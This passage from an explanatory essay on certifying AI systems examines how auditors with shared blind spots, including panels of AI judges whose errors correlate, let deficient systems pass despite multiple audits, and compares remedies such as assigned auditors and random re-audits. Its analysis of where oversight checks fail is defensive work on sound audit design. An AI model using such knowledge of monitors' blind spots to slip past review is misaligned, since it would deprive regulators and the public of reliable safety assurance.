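A regulator could instead require every system to pass two audits. If the auditors' errors are independent, the chance of a false pass falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But 17 sound systems fail instead of nine, because each has two chances to be wrongly failed.

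A second auditor helps much less if both auditors share a blind spot. Suppose both trust committee minutes too much, so they always pass the 10% of deficient systems whose faults appear only in other records. Each also independently passes 11.1% of the remaining deficient systems, so each still passes 20% of deficient systems overall. The chance that both pass a deficient system is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 11%.

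Auditors can also be too strict about the same harmless thing. The table shows the expected results for the 100 systems, first with independent errors and then with half of each kind of error shared. It includes a rule that requires a system to pass with two of three auditors.

| Rule | Deficient systems passed | Sound systems failed | Deficient passed, half of errors shared | Sound failed, half of errors shared |
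|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 2.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| First pass from up to five auditors | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Two passes from two auditors | 0.4 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 13.3 |
| Two passes from three auditors | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

When auditors tend to make the same errors, requiring two passes gives less protection. Shopping for a lenient auditor is also less likely to work, because the next auditor is more likely to repeat the last one's verdict.

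Shared errors also make auditors look more reliable. Kappa between two of these auditors is 0.31 when their errors are independent and 0.63 when they share half of their errors. Yet the auditors who share errors are no more accurate, and under the two-pass rule they let through nearly three times as many deficient systems. A regulator that required a kappa of at least 0.6 would reject the pair with independent errors, even though that pair gives better protection.

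### What each use can tolerate

Choosing between these rules means deciding how much worse a false pass is than a wrongful failure. Suppose a false pass is twice as bad when the verdict is a public grade, which readers can weigh against other information. Suppose it is 30 times as bad when a hospital buys only certified diagnostic software, and 1,000 times as bad when the verdict decides whether a system that could cause a catastrophe may be deployed. The table shows the total harm from each rule, measured in wrongful failures, if errors are independent.

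| Rule | Public grade | Purchasing condition | Dangerous deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 13 | 69 | 2,009 |
| First pass from up to five auditors | 13 | 202 | 6,723 |
| Two passes from two auditors | 18 | 29 | 417 |
| Two passes from three auditors | 5 | 34 | 1,043 |
| Refuse every system | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Requiring passes from two auditors is worse for a public grade than relying on one audit, because it fails too many sound systems. For the hospital, it is the best of these rules. For the dangerous system, refusing every deployment is better than using any of these rules, so none of these audits is good enough to justify deployment.

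Requiring passes from four auditors would reduce the last figure to 47, but only if their errors were independent. If all four shared the blind spot, one deficient system in ten would still pass, at a cost of 1,000. The table also leaves out the auditors' fees, and it overstates the cost of failing a sound system if the company can quickly correct the mistake.

### Averaging scores

Some schemes average several assessors' scores instead of counting passes, as the AI Safety Index does. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

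R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the reliability (ICC) of one assessor's scores and n is the number of assessors. If one assessor has a reliability of 0.6, the average of two has 0.75 and the average of three has 0.82. Reaching 0.9 takes six.

Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel out, but if every auditor is too generous by the same amount, the average is too generous by that amount.

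Suppose a company deserves 60 points and the pass mark is 65. All the auditors trust its paperwork too much, which adds 8 points to each score, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. If those errors follow a bell curve, one auditor would wrongly pass the company 69% of the time. The average of four auditors would pass it 84% of the time, and the average of nine 93%. Adding auditors makes a wrong pass more likely because it brings the average closer to 68 rather than 60. The Spearman–Brown formula does not correct for this shared error, because it counts whatever the assessors have in common as the truth.

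### Why people make the same mistakes separately

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers did not allow the students to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran all 27 on another million tests.

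The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson had carefully checked the instructions and did not blame them. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. Two auditors who have never met might likewise both accept signed minutes as proof that a committee approved a change in time.

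The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It shows only that using several programs may help less than it would if their errors were independent, not that it is pointless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents produced 48 working programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different companies' agents, and in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same tests. Many programs used the wrong circle in a geometry problem.

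Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of all the failures came from one very poor program, which two better ones could outvote. Voting could not correct mistakes that most of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### AI assessors and shared blind spots

A certification body might hope to get several opinions cheaply by asking several AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

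n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. In the main test it was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide about twice as many independent votes.

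Some of these errors may have been reasonable minority views, and the models are no longer the best available. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that a panel of ten models was worth only about 3.5 independent judges. Two models that differed only in the random numbers used in training had more correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models did on average (0.24). Using different models therefore helps, but much less than the size of the panel suggests.

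*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence undetected. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator might appoint an auditor who is completely independent of the developer, but the audit would still get a 0 if that auditor used the developer's own model to analyse the developer's account of events.

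The paper models shared errors with the same calculation that gave the 11% above. If γ is the chance that a fault falls in the shared blind spot and q is each reviewer's chance of missing any other fault, then the chance that k reviewers all miss it is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding auditors shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change γ. In the example, three auditors would still pass 10.1% of deficient systems, and adding more could not bring that below 10%.

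Ghanem and Al-Bander base their numbers on assumptions, not real audits. They also point out that comparing reviewers in pairs can't establish the size of the blind spot, because two models that fit the same data on pairs can give very different results for larger panels. In one model, all nine reviewers miss the same 4.6% of faults, and in the other they all miss the same 0.9%. To tell which is right, a certification body would need to give cases with known faults to panels of at least three reviewers.

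Even with two auditors, a study would need about 100 deficient cases to distinguish reliably between a 4% and an 11% chance that both auditors pass a deficient case. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deficient cases with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

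### Comparing the remedies

In the example with 100 systems, assigning auditors would reduce the share of deficient systems among those that pass from 7% to 2.4%. Assignment would not reduce that share further unless the auditors also became more accurate. They did in Gujarat, but the reform there included more than assignment.

Under a disclosure rule, companies could still choose their auditors but would have to report every audit they begin. A system that passed its first audit would still have a 2.4% chance of being deficient. If the company had changed nothing between audits, the chance would be 16% after one failure and a pass, and 61% after two failures and a pass. A regulator would have to register each audit when the company signs the contract, because otherwise a company could cancel an audit after seeing a bad draft to avoid reporting it.

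In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration considered a similar rule that would require researchers to tell an ethics board about earlier reviews of the same study. The evidence of board shopping was only anecdotal, according to Relias Media's *Under scrutiny*, and the agency dropped the idea in *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), three years before Kutz reported the results of the undercover test. Disclosure, unlike assignment, also doesn't catch a company that goes to the most lenient auditor first, because that company has no failures to disclose.

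Giving a second audit only to companies near the pass line costs less than auditing everyone twice, and it suits disagreements caused by individual errors. It has to cover companies on both sides of the line. If only failed companies were audited again, and passing the second audit was enough, the chance of a false pass would rise from 20% to as much as 36%. This remedy also misses large shared errors, because a company that every auditor overrates by 20 points may score far from the line. In Gujarat, many false readings were just inside the legal limit, so extra checks on readings near the limit would have found them. But auditors who knew about such checks could have reported lower readings to avoid them.

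Random re-audits cover companies regardless of their score. Duflo and colleagues announced that each reading had a 20% chance of being re-checked, but the visits were unannounced. If a regulator re-audited 20% of the systems that passed in the example, it would catch an average of about 0.3 deficient systems, out of two, and wrongly fail 1.6 sound ones. When the second auditor contradicted the first, the second would therefore be wrong five times out of six, so the regulator should get another review before punishing anyone. The main benefits of random re-audits are deterrence and a measure of how often auditors disagree.

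For a public grade, disclosure may be enough, because it is inexpensive and readers can judge the record themselves. A buyer with more at stake has reason to want an assigned auditor and a second audit. For a dangerous deployment, assigned auditors and random re-audits would both be sensible. The second auditor would use different tools and collect evidence separately. The regulator would also need to test the auditors on cases with planted faults, since a second auditor who misses the same faults as the first would only confirm the false pass.
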